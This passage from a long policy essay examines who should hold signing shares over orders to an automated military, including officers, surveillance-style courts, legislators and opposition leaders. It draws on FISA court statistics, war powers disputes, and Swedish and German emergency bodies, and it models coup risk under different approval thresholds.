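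The government gave notice of its appeal within two weeks, and Kelly replied that "these guys don't know when to quit" (OPB, *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment*, 2026). Three appeals judges heard the case in May, and Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* described them as likely to side with Kelly. In November the House shelved an attempt to impeach Hegseth on charges that included retaliation against Kelly (Murray, *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*, 2026).

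Leon's ruling protects a retired officer's speech but gives serving officers no clearer right to refuse orders. The arguments on appeal are more useful for deciding whether officers should hold a share. The government's lawyer argued that Kelly's later criticism of military decisions showed he really meant troops to disobey lawful orders. He did not defend illegal ones. Judge Karen Henderson was sympathetic. According to Reason (2026), she said that Kelly's criticism of National Guard deployments in cities could only mean he wanted the deployments stopped.

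If a general refused to sign an order on legal grounds, critics would likewise say that the objection was a pretext for opposing the policy, and sometimes they would be right.

### Separating legality from policy

Legality and policy overlap because applying the law of war requires judgment. Kehler's legal principles include military necessity and proportionality. An officer who finds an attack disproportionate has reached a legal conclusion partly by weighing its military value, which is close to asking whether the attack is a good idea. The signature scheme cannot distinguish a refusal on legal grounds from one on policy grounds, because both result in a missing signature.

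Asking officers only narrow questions would reduce the overlap. An officer could certify that the order came through the proper channel, that the intended targets were lawful, and that an operation presented as base protection really was one. Officers are better placed than legislators or judges to assess the last point, because someone who has planned deployments can see that a force is far too large to guard a base or is heading for the parliament instead. Anyone who refuses to certify should have to give written reasons and identify the legal rule at stake.

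A senior military lawyer is one candidate to hold a share. Congress has barred Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent legal advice of the services' top lawyers. A lawyer would be less tempted than a commander to judge strategy, but might also be worse at noticing that an order's military purpose was false. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs might be better at noticing this, but would be more tempted to judge strategy. Because the chairman commands no forces, a share would give the chairman the power to refuse without control of any forces. Congress would still have to change the chairman's role, because requiring the chairman's signature goes beyond asking for advice.

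The other holders should be able to outvote the officer. As calculated earlier, requiring the president and any three of four other holders lets a plotting president succeed 0.37% of the time and blocks 14.7% of justified orders. If one of those four is an officer whose approval is always required, along with the president's and that of any two of the other three, a plotting president succeeds slightly less often, 0.28% of the time, but the rule blocks 21.3% of justified orders. Requiring the officer's signature therefore adds little protection against a coup, and it recreates the bargaining power that Japan's army used.

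Giving a second officer a share is also a poor choice if the two officers are likely to decide alike, as they are when they rose through the same hierarchy and share a commander. Suppose the president needs the agreement of any two of four other holders. A plotting president succeeds 5.2% of the time if all four decide independently. If two of them are officers who always vote together, winning over that pair is enough, and the success rate roughly doubles to 10.9%.

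### Refusing when there are no soldiers

The case for a military share becomes stronger as machines replace soldiers. In a human army, a general who doubts an order can question and delay it, and lower-ranking officers may refuse it. In an automated army, the order can go straight to the machines. A general without a share could still advise, resign or speak out, but none of these would stop a machine that already had a valid order.

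Feaver testified that engineers could have removed people from nuclear command decades ago, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought this "foolhardy in the extreme". People make mistakes, but they can also notice when something has gone wrong. Giving one officer a share would keep a little of that protection, though far less than an army gets from needing thousands of people to cooperate, particularly if the officer sees only a summary.

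Standing authorizations give officers a second opportunity to refuse. Under the arrangement described earlier, the holders approve limits in advance and a commander signs each operation within them. That commander can decline to start a plainly illegal operation, even if officers have no vote on the authorization. Requiring a second officer from another command to sign large operations would extend this protection without giving the armed forces more say in policy.

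Either arrangement could fail if officers took shortcuts for convenience. Feaver described a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions encourage subordinates to find workarounds that their superiors do not know about. A busy general might leave the signing card with an aide, or two commanders might agree to approve each other's requests unread. They would have good reason to do so, because each missing signature would delay an operation they wanted to carry out. A plotter could exploit these habits to obtain signatures without persuading the officers.

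## Can judges approve military action in advance?

Judges could sensibly approve a few kinds of military action in advance, above all planned deployments inside the country, but most military decisions lack the settled facts and clear legal question that a judge needs. The best evidence of how judges would behave comes from a secret American court that approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. Its record suggests that a judge's approval offers little protection when the government supplies all the facts.

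### How the surveillance court works

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after years of hearings about surveillance of Americans with little or no oversight. By then, the Supreme Court had held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, forbids surveillance for domestic security without independent judicial oversight (Donohue, 2021).

The Chief Justice of the United States chooses the court's eleven judges from among sitting federal district judges, for terms of at most seven years. The Senate does not vote on them again. Critics call this method partisan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence* (2014), and Republican presidents had appointed most of the judges who had served by then.

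The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has one judge on duty each week. The court says it requires a draft application at least seven days before the government wants a ruling, and does not reveal who will be on duty until that deadline has passed. This stops the government from choosing a sympathetic judge. If each of the court's eleven judges would independently approve an improper request 10% of the time, a government that could ask them one after another would get approval 69% of the time. O'Hanlon's proposal to let any two Supreme Court justices approve a nuclear strike lacks this protection.

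Only the government appears before the judge. It must show probable cause, which is well short of proof, that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone or account in question. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the draft application, questions the government and writes the judge an analysis of the application's weaknesses. The judge can then approve the request, ask for more facts, hold a hearing, impose conditions or signal a refusal. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed.

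In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance before a judge approves it, but must inform a judge and apply within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance stops and the government generally cannot use what it learned. This works tolerably well for surveillance because the government can discard a recording, but a judge's later refusal cannot undo a shooting or a coup that succeeded within the week.

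Edward Snowden's disclosure of secret surveillance programmes in 2013 prompted reforms that made the proceedings slightly less one-sided. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022) examines those reforms. Since 2015 the court has had a pool of outside advisers with security clearances. It must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds this inappropriate. Most applications depend on the facts about one person, and the court seldom thinks it needs an adviser for those.

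### What the approval rate means

For decades the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court almost never refused an application. A table by the privacy group EPIC, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, lists no rejections among roughly 15,000 applications up to 2002. In *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, the law scholar Conor Clarke counts eleven denials among 33,900 requests through 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%.

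These figures cover only final applications. When a judge signals a refusal, the government usually rewrites or drops the draft, so no denial appears in the count. For 2017, the Justice Department reported 1,349 final applications for surveillance or searches and no denials, according to FPRI's *The 2017 FISA Reporting Season Has Ended* (2018). But the courts' administrative office counts drafts, and for the same year it recorded 71 that the court denied at least in part. The table uses the administrative office's method, with figures from EPIC and, for 2025, from the Department of Justice (2026).

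| Year | Draft applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part or in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 (69%) | 353 (26%) | 71 (5%) |
| 2020 | 489 | 334 (68%) | 121 (25%) | 34 (7%) |
| 2023 | 363 | 270 (74%) | 78 (21%) | 14 (4%) |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 (61%) | 82 (32%) | 18 (7%) |

Only three of the 18 denials in 2025 were complete. Still, the judges changed or refused nearly two-fifths of the drafts, which is strong evidence against the idea that they sign whatever they receive.

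Clarke argues that the approval rate could not, in any case, show that judges defer to the government. An application takes time and puts the agency's reputation at risk, and an agency that has filed tens of thousands of them knows what judges accept. It would still often file a request with an 80% chance of success, but the judge's early signal lets the government strengthen or abandon doubtful requests, which brings the rate close to 100%. Judges also hear only from the government on criminal wiretap requests, and they approved almost the same share, 99.93% of 50,419 requests between 1968 and 2012.

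A court's high approval rate could mean that it approves everything or that it receives only sound requests. To find out which, someone has to compare approved applications with the government's own files. The Justice Department's inspector general did this after the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, became a political scandal.

### The Carter Page applications

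Inspector General Michael Horowitz told Congress that the four Page applications contained 17 significant errors and omissions (*Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*, 2023). The first had seven, and the number grew with the renewals. The errors occurred mainly because FBI agents had not told the Justice Department's lawyers everything they knew. For example, in January 2017 a source behind reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, gave the FBI strong reasons to doubt those reports, but later applications left this out (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *Review of Four FISA Applications*). The ACLU's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2020), filed in a surveillance lawsuit, notes that the Justice Department conceded the errors weakened its case for probable cause.

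Four different judges approved the applications, but each read the government's account of the facts, so the second, third and fourth added little protection. The FBI had also given the case attention. In a report quoted by Fortune (2019), the inspector general blamed "three separate, hand-picked teams" working on an investigation that FBI officials expected others to scrutinize.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) then examined 29 other applications and found problems in all of them. For four, the FBI could not find the file that was supposed to document each factual claim. The Justice Department later reported 209 errors in the sample to the court and judged four of them material.

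The low number of material errors somewhat supports Clarke's view that the government filters carefully. But the government itself decided which errors were material. The audit also mostly tested whether documents supported the statements in an application. This is a poor way to find facts that agents left out, and such omissions were the most serious problem in the Page case. Supervisors had signed forms certifying that they had checked the files, but the files seldom contained other evidence of this.

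Defendants can challenge criminal wiretap evidence at trial, but this rarely happens with foreign-intelligence surveillance. The government announced that it meant to use such evidence in only six criminal proceedings in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. Since Congress tightened the application process in 2024, applicants must disclose facts they know of that might favour the target, and the same judge generally handles every renewal of an order against an American.

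Any key holder who relies on one account of the facts has the same weakness as these judges. As calculated earlier, a plotting president who needs approval from any three of four other holders succeeds 0.37% of the time. Suppose the president instead gives all four a falsified file that makes the order look justified, and each approves it 90% of the time, as they would a justified order. The plot then succeeds 95% of the time. Replacing one of the holders with a judge would not help unless the judge had another source of information.

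### The proposal for a "drone court"

In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. He asked the court to allow lethal force only if Anwar posed an imminent threat that nothing less could stop. Judge John Bates, who also presided over the surveillance court, dismissed the case, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*. He held that the father had no standing to sue for his adult son and that the Constitution left such military judgments to the elected branches. Bates acknowledged that it was odd for the government to need a judge's approval to wiretap an American abroad but not to kill one. A drone strike killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in September 2011.

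Some politicians wanted to remove this oddity by having judges approve such killings too. HuffPost reported that Senator Angus King raised the idea of a special court in February 2013, at John Brennan's confirmation hearings as CIA director. Senator Dianne Feinstein and the former defense secretary Robert Gates were open to it. Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, preferred a panel inside the executive branch. emptywheel's *Shorter Neal Katyal Please Appoint Me Judge* (2013), a hostile blog post, objected that Katyal had been acting solicitor general when the government was fighting the al-Aulaqi lawsuit.

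Jeh Johnson, who had recently left his post as the Pentagon's top lawyer, gave the fullest reply in *Jeh Johnson Speech on "A 'Drone Court'"* (2013). He accepted that judges would add independence and credibility, but expected them to grant almost every request because the government would present a compelling case and nobody would answer it. He predicted that critics would soon call the new court a rubber stamp too. He also thought many judges would refuse to see issuing death warrants as their job. He cited opponents including James Robertson, a former surveillance court judge who believed that judges need to hear both sides.

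Johnson then went through the government's four conditions for killing an American abroad. The target had to be a senior al-Qaeda leader planning to kill Americans, the threat had to be imminent, capture had to be infeasible, and the attack had to comply with the law of war. He thought a judge could plausibly decide only the first. Imminence and the feasibility of capture change too fast, and he had seen the feasibility of one capture change several times in a night. If officers had to return to a judge after each change, he feared they would stop reassessing. They might also avoid learning who was in a training camp, because identifying an American would trigger extra procedure.

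His point about changing facts is persuasive, but a judge could still decide the question that doesn't change once, in advance, and leave the rest to a commander at the time of the attack. Johnson doubted that even this was worth the trouble, since the president would still need an exception for emergencies. He also saw a constitutional obstacle. Surveillance orders grew out of ordinary search warrants, and judges have no similar tradition of authorizing attacks.

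### Conditions in advance, review afterwards

The law professor Stephen Vladeck proposed damages suits in place of a drone court. Congress would let the relatives of someone killed unlawfully sue, perhaps for a nominal sum. A judge would then hear both sides, with time to examine the evidence and no power to delay an operation. Congress has not passed such a law. Relatives of Anwar al-Aulaqi, another American killed with him, and al-Aulaqi's teenage son sued anyway, and in 2014 a judge ruled that the case could be heard but that existing law gave them no remedy.

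Damages might make officials more careful about whom they kill, but would be almost useless against a coup, because a successful plotter could ignore the judgment or replace the judge.

Israel's Supreme Court also chose to review military action afterward, but it set conditions in advance. In December 2006 it ruled on a petition against the army's policy of killing members of armed Palestinian groups. The justices refused to declare such killings always lawful or always unlawful. The army needed strong and convincing evidence that the person was taking a direct part in hostilities. It could not kill someone it could arrest without too much risk to soldiers, and the expected harm to bystanders could not be out of proportion to the military gain. Each attack required a thorough and independent investigation afterward, which the courts could review.

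This arrangement avoided Johnson's problem, because no judge had to follow events through the night. But it relied heavily on commanders to apply the conditions honestly. In 2008 the newspaper *Haaretz* published army documents suggesting that commanders had planned to kill men they could have arrested. The army denied breaking the court's rules.

### Which orders resemble a warrant

When judges review a warrant application, they decide whether facts about a named target, which will probably still be true next week, meet a legal standard. A long-planned operation against a named person is similar, but defense against incoming missiles leaves no time for an application. Moving a brigade nearer a border leaves plenty of time but raises no legal question that a judge could answer, and whether a war is worth fighting is a matter of policy. In an automated army, orders of these last three kinds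 would probably far outnumber orders for planned operations against named people.

Standing authorizations are a better fit for judges, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already approves something similar. Under Section 702, its judges review the rules for monitoring foreigners abroad but don't rule on individual targets, of whom there were about 350,000 in 2025. If the judges find the rules deficient, the government must fix them within 30 days or stop the monitoring. The court reports that it has found legal deficiencies three times and that every Section 702 application since 2015 has led to substantive changes.

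Even after the court approved the rules, agencies read them differently. In 2015 the Justice Department told the court that any FBI search of the collected data had to be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Horowitz found that the FBI's own lawyers had understood the standard differently, and a senior FBI official said the confusion led to numerous violations. Judges who approved a standing authorization for armed machines could face the same problem, so the reports they receive on its use should preferably come from someone outside the chain of command.

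### Armed machines at home

Domestic deployment is the military decision best suited to a judge. The exceptions to the general ban on using federal forces for law enforcement depend on legal tests. One exception lets the president use force when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, and judges know better than most people whether the courts are still working.

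A 1792 militia law required a judge to certify that resistance to federal law was too strong for the courts and marshals before the president could use the militia to enforce it. The president needed no certificate to call out the militia against an invasion. In August 1794 Justice James Wilson certified that resistance was too strong in western Pennsylvania, where farmers were violently resisting a tax on whiskey, and President Washington then called out about 13,000 militiamen. Congress dropped the requirement in 1795. This case shows that the procedure can work in a real emergency, but it is only one case, and it did not test the procedure against a president plotting a coup.

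A deployment also needs much less secrecy than a wiretap, because people can see armed machines in their streets. The city could answer the government's account in court, as several states have done in lawsuits over the National Guard. A judge would then hear about the forged report or the peaceful demonstration that the government had called a riot. Drawing the judges at random would again prevent the government from picking favorable ones. If each judge independently errs 10% of the time in either direction, a panel of three deciding by majority would approve 2.8% of improper deployments and block 2.8% of justified ones.

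### The costs of a judge's signature

A judge's approval makes an order look lawful to everyone who hears of it. This is useful when the order is lawful, but if a plotter has deceived the judge, the approval could persuade police officers, soldiers and other key holders to go along with an order they would otherwise have questioned.

Secret hearings can also produce secret law. For years the surveillance court accepted a reading of one statute that let the government collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this only through Snowden's leaks. In 2015 an appeals court that had heard both sides held that the statute did not permit the programme. McNeal (2015) proposes automatic review by a higher court whenever the surveillance court makes a substantial interpretation of law. A court overseeing armed machines could similarly rule in secret that "protecting a base"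 includes occupying the streets around it.

Judges who approved an order would also have to recuse themselves from any later lawsuit about it. Their colleagues would hear the case, and might hesitate to rule that a fellow judge had helped cause an unlawful killing. A government could assign approvals to a separate panel, but its members would still belong to the same judiciary.

Giving judges the power to halt an order would avoid most of these problems. They would act only when someone with a real grievance brought a case, as they ordinarily do, and they would hear both sides. Until they ruled, the order would not have judicial approval. They could send a signed stop command directly to the machines, so the ruling would not depend on the executive obeying it.

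Courts alone may be too slow to stop a coup. In 1952 a judge took three weeks to rule against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and the Supreme Court took another five to uphold the ruling. A plotter could also arrest the judges, which would leave the machines running if judges only had the power to halt them, but idle if the machines needed a judge's signature to move.

A short time limit would combine the two powers. A domestic deployment approved by the other key holders could begin at once, but it would end after three days unless a panel of judges heard from the people affected and confirmed it. Arresting the judges would then end the deployment instead of prolonging it. Three days is long enough to seize a capital, so judges should have to approve in advance any order that sends machines into the legislature, the courts or the broadcasters.

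## Should legislators and opposition leaders hold a share?

A whole legislature is too slow to sign urgent military orders. The US Congress has 535 members, and its fast-track procedure for ending a war allows up to 18 days for a vote in each chamber and six more to reconcile their texts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025). A few legislators on a secure line could answer within minutes. If one of them led the opposition, the group would include someone who has a lot to lose in a coup. But opposition leaders also gain when a government fails, so they may have reason to refuse an order they think is justified.

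### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in November 1973. It requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report to the leaders of both chambers within 48 hours. If Congress has not declared war or authorized the operation within 60 days, the president must end it. The president can take another 30 days if the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

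The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to end a military operation after 60 days unless both chambers vote for it, but the operation continues if the president doesn't stop it. Members who want to end a war therefore have to pass a measure of their own. The law let the two chambers order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. After *INS v. Chadha* cast doubt on that power, Congress added a fast-track procedure for joint resolutions, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so any 34 senators can block an override and let the war continue. In 2019 both chambers voted to end American support for the Saudi-led campaign in Yemen. President Trump vetoed the measure, and the Senate voted 53 to 45 to override him, short of the two-thirds required.

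The 2026 war with Iran, which began on February 28 without authorization from Congress, tested the 60-day deadline. As the deadline arrived on April 30, the Senate rejected withdrawal 47–50, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026). The first attempt after the deadline failed 49–51 and was the seventh so far, according to States Newsroom's *US Senate again rejects resolution to force authorization for Iran war* (2026). On June 23 the Senate passed a House resolution to end the war, 50–48. Senator Jack Reed's office said this was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had approved a concurrent resolution directing a president to end a conflict. The resolution was non-binding, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that it passed only because two Republican opponents were absent.

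A share in the decision to start an operation is worth more than a vote on whether to stop it, because some legislators are reluctant to stop a war that has already started. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, argued that an immediate withdrawal from the Iran war would endanger Americans, regardless of how it had begun (Washington Examiner's *Trump avoids Iran setback with Senate war powers vote*).

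The Resolution also covers only "hostilities", which it does not define. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air campaign in Libya fell short of hostilities, and the Trump administration made the same argument in November 2025 about its strikes on suspected drug boats. Ravert (2026), in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*, connects these disputes to drones and cyber operations, which are quick and rarely amount to "war" in the legal sense. One test government lawyers have used for war is whether American personnel face significant risk. An automated army would expose very few of them, so a president could make a similar argument about almost any operation. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* adds that legislatures already struggle to learn the facts about small operations, and that autonomous cyber tools could draw a country into a conflict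 without advance notice. If weapons required a legislator's signature to operate, that requirement would apply however lawyers classified the operation.

Congress has also written something close to standing authorizations, such as its 2002 authorization for war against Iraq, which had no expiry date. President Trump cited it in 2020 for the strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and President Biden cited it in 2021 for attacks on Iran-backed militias, according to the National Constitution Center's *Does the War Powers Resolution debate take on a new context*. Legislators who sign a standing authorization for armed machines should therefore insist on an expiry date.

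### The Gang of Eight

The executive already informs a small group of legislators about its most secret operations. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees of both chambers before starting a covert action, an operation in which the United States hides its role. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Erwin, 2013) explains that since 1980 the law has allowed the president to limit this notice to eight members in extraordinary circumstances that affect vital national interests. This "Gang of Eight" consists of the Speaker, the House minority leader, the Senate majority and minority leaders, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Each party holds four of the eight places, regardless of which party controls Congress.

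None of the eight can stop an operation. The statute expressly does not require the intelligence committees to approve an operation before it starts. Members who object can press the president in private, but secrecy rules keep them from telling colleagues or the public what they object to.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, ran into these limits in July 2003. The White House had told him and a few other leaders about a programme that intercepted Americans' international communications without warrants. Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, so he could not fully evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it only after the *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. President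 Bush defended the programme partly by saying he had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. Jane Harman, Rockefeller's counterpart in the House, objected that the programme was not a covert action, so the full committees should have heard about it.

Presidents usually give the same leaders advance notice of major military operations, but this is largely a courtesy. In June 2025 the administration told Republican leaders before it bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees reportedly learned of the attack afterwards, although the White House said it had called the Senate minority leader beforehand. In January 2026 congressional leaders heard about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, only once it was under way. Trump said they were not told earlier because Congress tends to leak.

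A command-key share would make such calls much harder to skip when the president needed the holder's signature. The holder could also insist on having a lawyer and a technical adviser with security clearances. Without these advisers, a legislator would be in Rockefeller's position, except that the public would reasonably treat the legislator's signature as an endorsement.

### Sweden's War Delegation

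Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, elects a War Delegation after every general election. If the country is at war or in danger of war, the delegation can replace the whole parliament. In *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap*, a bill to strengthen the constitution's rules for war and other crises, the Swedish government argued that the delegation's 51 people are easier to protect and move than the Riksdag's 349 members. Because the Riksdag chooses the delegation in advance, the parties do not have to negotiate over places during an attack.

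The delegation that the Riksdag elected on October 13 has 50 members, plus the Speaker as chair (Riksdag, 2026). The Social Democrats have 15 seats, the Moderates 11, the Sweden Democrats 9 and the Left Party 4. The Centre Party, the Christian Democrats and the Greens have 3 each, and the Liberals have 2.

A separate body, the Advisory Council on Foreign Affairs, decides when the delegation takes over. It consists of the Speaker and nine other members of parliament. Under *The Instrument of Government*, the main part of Sweden's constitution, the council decides alone in wartime, after consulting the prime minister if possible. If there is only a danger of war, the prime minister and six council members must agree. A prime minister therefore cannot replace the full parliament with the delegation just by announcing a threat. But if war prevents the council from meeting, the government decides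 alone, so a plotter would have a reason to stop the council from meeting.

Once active, the delegation has all of parliament's powers except over certain decisions about elections. It decides by majority and sets its own procedures. No general rule sets a quorum, so in principle a few members could act for all. Either the delegation or the government can return power to the full parliament.

Sweden has never activated the delegation, so nobody knows how it would behave. *Valberedningens förslag* (2022) listed Ulf Kristersson among the nominees. He became prime minister later the same month, and the rules at the time let ministers keep their seats. On November 11, 2026, the Riksdag gave final approval to constitutional amendments that require a member who becomes a minister to leave the delegation. From January 2027 the Speaker will also lose the right to vote, and a 51st elected member will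 replace that vote.

The government's bill also stops parties from pooling their votes to win extra seats on the delegation. In the current parliament, four left and centre parties joined forces in October to secure a majority on all 15 parliamentary committees (Söderström 2026, *De blir ordförande i riksdagens utskott*). Those four parties hold 25 of the delegation's 50 elected seats and the other four hold the rest, so one extra seat could change the result of every party-line vote.

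Sweden's War Delegation would pass laws and budgets, while the government continued to command the forces. The constitution lets the government use them against an armed attack without asking parliament. Sweden is therefore a useful model for choosing legislators in advance and in proportion to party strength, but it offers no evidence on how well they would handle military orders.

### Germany's Joint Committee and the Bundestag's approval

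Germany's equivalent is the Joint Committee, which has 48 members. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, supplies 32 of them in proportion to the strength of its parties. The other 16 come from the Bundesrat, which represents the states, and their state governments cannot tell them how to vote. Members of the federal government cannot fill any of the Bundestag's 32 seats on the committee.

During an attack or an imminent threat of one, the committee can take over if it finds that the Bundestag cannot meet in time. This finding needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including the votes of more than half of all members. If all 48 members vote, 17 can block the takeover, so opposition parties with just over a third of the seats would have a veto. Once it takes over, the committee can use the powers of both chambers, but it cannot amend the constitution, and the Bundestag and Bundesrat can later repeal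 its laws. Like the Swedish delegation, it has never had to act.

The committee can also declare a state of defence, which transfers command of the forces from the defence minister to the chancellor. If an armed attack prevents the responsible bodies from deciding at once, the constitution treats the declaration as made when the attack began. The chancellor can therefore command the country's defence even when no legislators can meet.

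Germany has much more experience with legislative approval of ordinary deployments abroad. In 1994 its Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the Bundestag's approval before sending armed forces on such missions, and a 2005 law set out the procedure. The government's request specifies the task, the area, the maximum number of troops and the duration, usually a year at most. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. When waiting would be dangerous, the government can act first and ask afterwards, but it must end the mission if the Bundestag refuses.

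These mandates are probably the best working model for a standing authorization. They set limits in advance, expire unless the Bundestag renews them and leave daily orders to commanders. In the first two decades after the ruling, the Bundestag never refused a request. As with the American surveillance court, this could mean that members were too compliant or that governments asked only for what they expected to get. But approval takes only a simple majority, which a government normally has, so the opposition can debate a mandate but not block it.

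### What an opposition holder would add

Unlike a general or a judge, the leader of the opposition would have almost no chance of keeping a post after a coup. The opposition leader's aims also usually lie outside the range of aims within the government, so that leader's veto is unlikely to be redundant, or "absorbed" in the terms of veto-player theory.

Party rivalry can also expose a weak case for force. On August 29, 2013, Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action against Syria in principle after a chemical attack near Damascus. Labour, the main opposition party, voted against him, as did some of his own party's MPs, and he lost by 285 votes to 272. Cameron accepted the result, although British law did not require him to.

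Rivals can also fail to agree on something most of them might accept, as happened the same evening. Labour's own text, which also left open the use of force but demanded stronger evidence first, failed too. Far more than half the members voted for one text or the other, but neither won a majority. Party rivalry prevented either a mistake or a compromise, depending on one's view of the proposed strikes.

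Germany offers a clearer case of an opposition voting against a deployment it supported. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted to send up to 3,900 troops to join the American campaign against terrorism. Some members of his coalition objected, so he combined the request with a vote of confidence. The opposition Christian Democrats and Free Democrats favoured the deployment but voted no because they would not express confidence in him. The request passed by 336 votes to 326. If it had needed an opposition signature, Schröder would have had to separate the two questions, which might have been an improvement. But the opposition could also have demanded something in return for signing.

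Critics will suspect such motives even when they are absent. When the House passed its Iran resolution during peace talks, Trump wrote that Democrats "would rather have our Country fail" than give him a victory, according to NPR's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026). He offered no evidence of this motive, and four Republicans had voted with the Democrats. But an opposition leader who refused to sign before a successful enemy attack would face the same accusation from many more people. A cautious politician might avoid either approving or refusing by asking for more information until it was too late to act. The system should record silence as a refusal and publish each holder's answer once secrecy is no longer necessary.

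An opposition leader who approves a war cannot easily criticize it later, and the public then loses its main source of organized criticism. Richard Gephardt, the House minority leader, was in this position after October 2002, when he supported President Bush's request for authority to attack Iraq, although about three-fifths of House Democrats voted against it. A leader who held a key would also know secrets that make open debate difficult. It may therefore be better for the opposition to nominate a senior legislator who does not lead the party, so that the leader stays free to object.

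A single opposition holder, like the Speaker in the nuclear proposals, would add little to the risk of leaks. Rockefeller's experience suggests that the holder should have staff, which would increase the risk.

### One share or a required signature

An opposition share can work in two ways. Under a plain 3-of-5 threshold, the other four holders can outvote the opposition holder. A stricter rule also requires three signatures, but one must be the opposition's.

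Suppose the president has already signed and needs two more signatures from the other four holders, each of whom approves 10% of improper orders and 90% of justified ones, as in earlier examples. Under the plain rule, an improper order succeeds 5.2% of the time. Under the strict rule, it succeeds 2.7% of the time, because it needs the signatures of the opposition holder (a 10% chance) and at least one of the other three (a 27.1% chance). The difference is small because all four holders are equally independent.

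Now suppose the other three are the president's allies, and each approves an improper order 80% of the time. At least two of them sign in 89.6% of cases, which is enough under the plain rule, and the opposition holder's occasional approval raises the president's chance of success to 91%. Under the strict rule, the president's chance is 9.9%, because the order cannot proceed without the opposition holder's approval.

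The next table adds a 4-of-5 threshold with no required opposition signature. Its last column covers the case where an opposition holder signs only 60% of justified orders in an effort to win concessions.

| Rule | Improper order approved, independent holders | Improper order approved, three allies | Justified order blocked | Justified order blocked if the opposition bargains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
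| 3-of-5 | 5.2% | 91% | 0.37% | 1.2% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.37% | 55% | 5.2% | 12.5% |
| 3-of-5 including the opposition | 2.7% | 9.9% | 10.1% | 40% |

A single opposition share under 3-of-5 is almost useless against a president whose allies hold the other shares. Its main value is that someone outside the government sees the order and can record a refusal. Raising the threshold to four adds only limited protection, because the president's allies often supply the other three signatures. Only a rule requiring the opposition's signature gives much protection against a bloc, but it also lets one politician hold up every order.

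This makes the required signature a poor choice for defending the country, but a much better one for sending armed machines into its own cities. Accepting a signature from either of two opposition legislators would make it less likely that one person's illness or stubbornness blocks an order, but two people from the same party would probably bargain together. In the United States, giving a sitting legislator a binding share would almost certainly require a constitutional amendment.

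### Who counts as the opposition?

Even in a two-party system, a badly written rule could give the opposition's share to the wrong party. If an American law gave the share to the House minority leader, it would go to the president's own party whenever the other party controlled the House. The rule should instead give the share to the largest party to which the president does not belong.

In a legislature with several parties, a party outside the government may still support it, so being outside the government is not a reliable test of opposition. From 2022 the Sweden Democrats had no ministers, but they had signed an agreement to support Ulf Kristersson's government and had voted to make him prime minister. A share reserved for "a party outside the government" could have gone to them. If only members who voted against the prime minister could choose the holder, the Sweden Democrats would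 have been excluded from the choice.

The opposition may also be tiny or divided. After Germany's two largest parties formed a coalition in 2013, the Greens and the Left together held only about a fifth of the Bundestag, too little to force an inquiry under the normal rules. The Bundestag temporarily lowered the requirement, but in 2016 the Constitutional Court rejected the Left's argument that the constitution itself guaranteed the opposition such powers. If a divided opposition has to choose one keyholder, its largest party will usually win, even if most of the other parties distrust it.

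Giving the majority a say in the choice would be worse. In 2025 the Bundestag rejected candidates whom the Left and the far-right AfD, its largest opposition party, had put forward for the panel that oversees the intelligence services. The majority may have had good reasons, but a government planning a coup could use the same power to exclude any holder who might refuse to go along.

A government can also try to replace opposition leaders with people it prefers. In 2020 Venezuela's Supreme Court removed the leaders of several major opposition parties and appointed others, some of whom those parties had expelled. The new leaders controlled the parties' names and symbols. A law that gave the share to the official leader of the largest opposition party would have given it to one of these appointees. If the opposition's elected legislators choose the holder by secret ballot, control of a party's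 leadership is less useful to a plotter, though the plotter can still bribe legislators one at a time. Legislators who have switched sides since the election should not be able to vote, because a president could have allies join the opposition to influence the choice.

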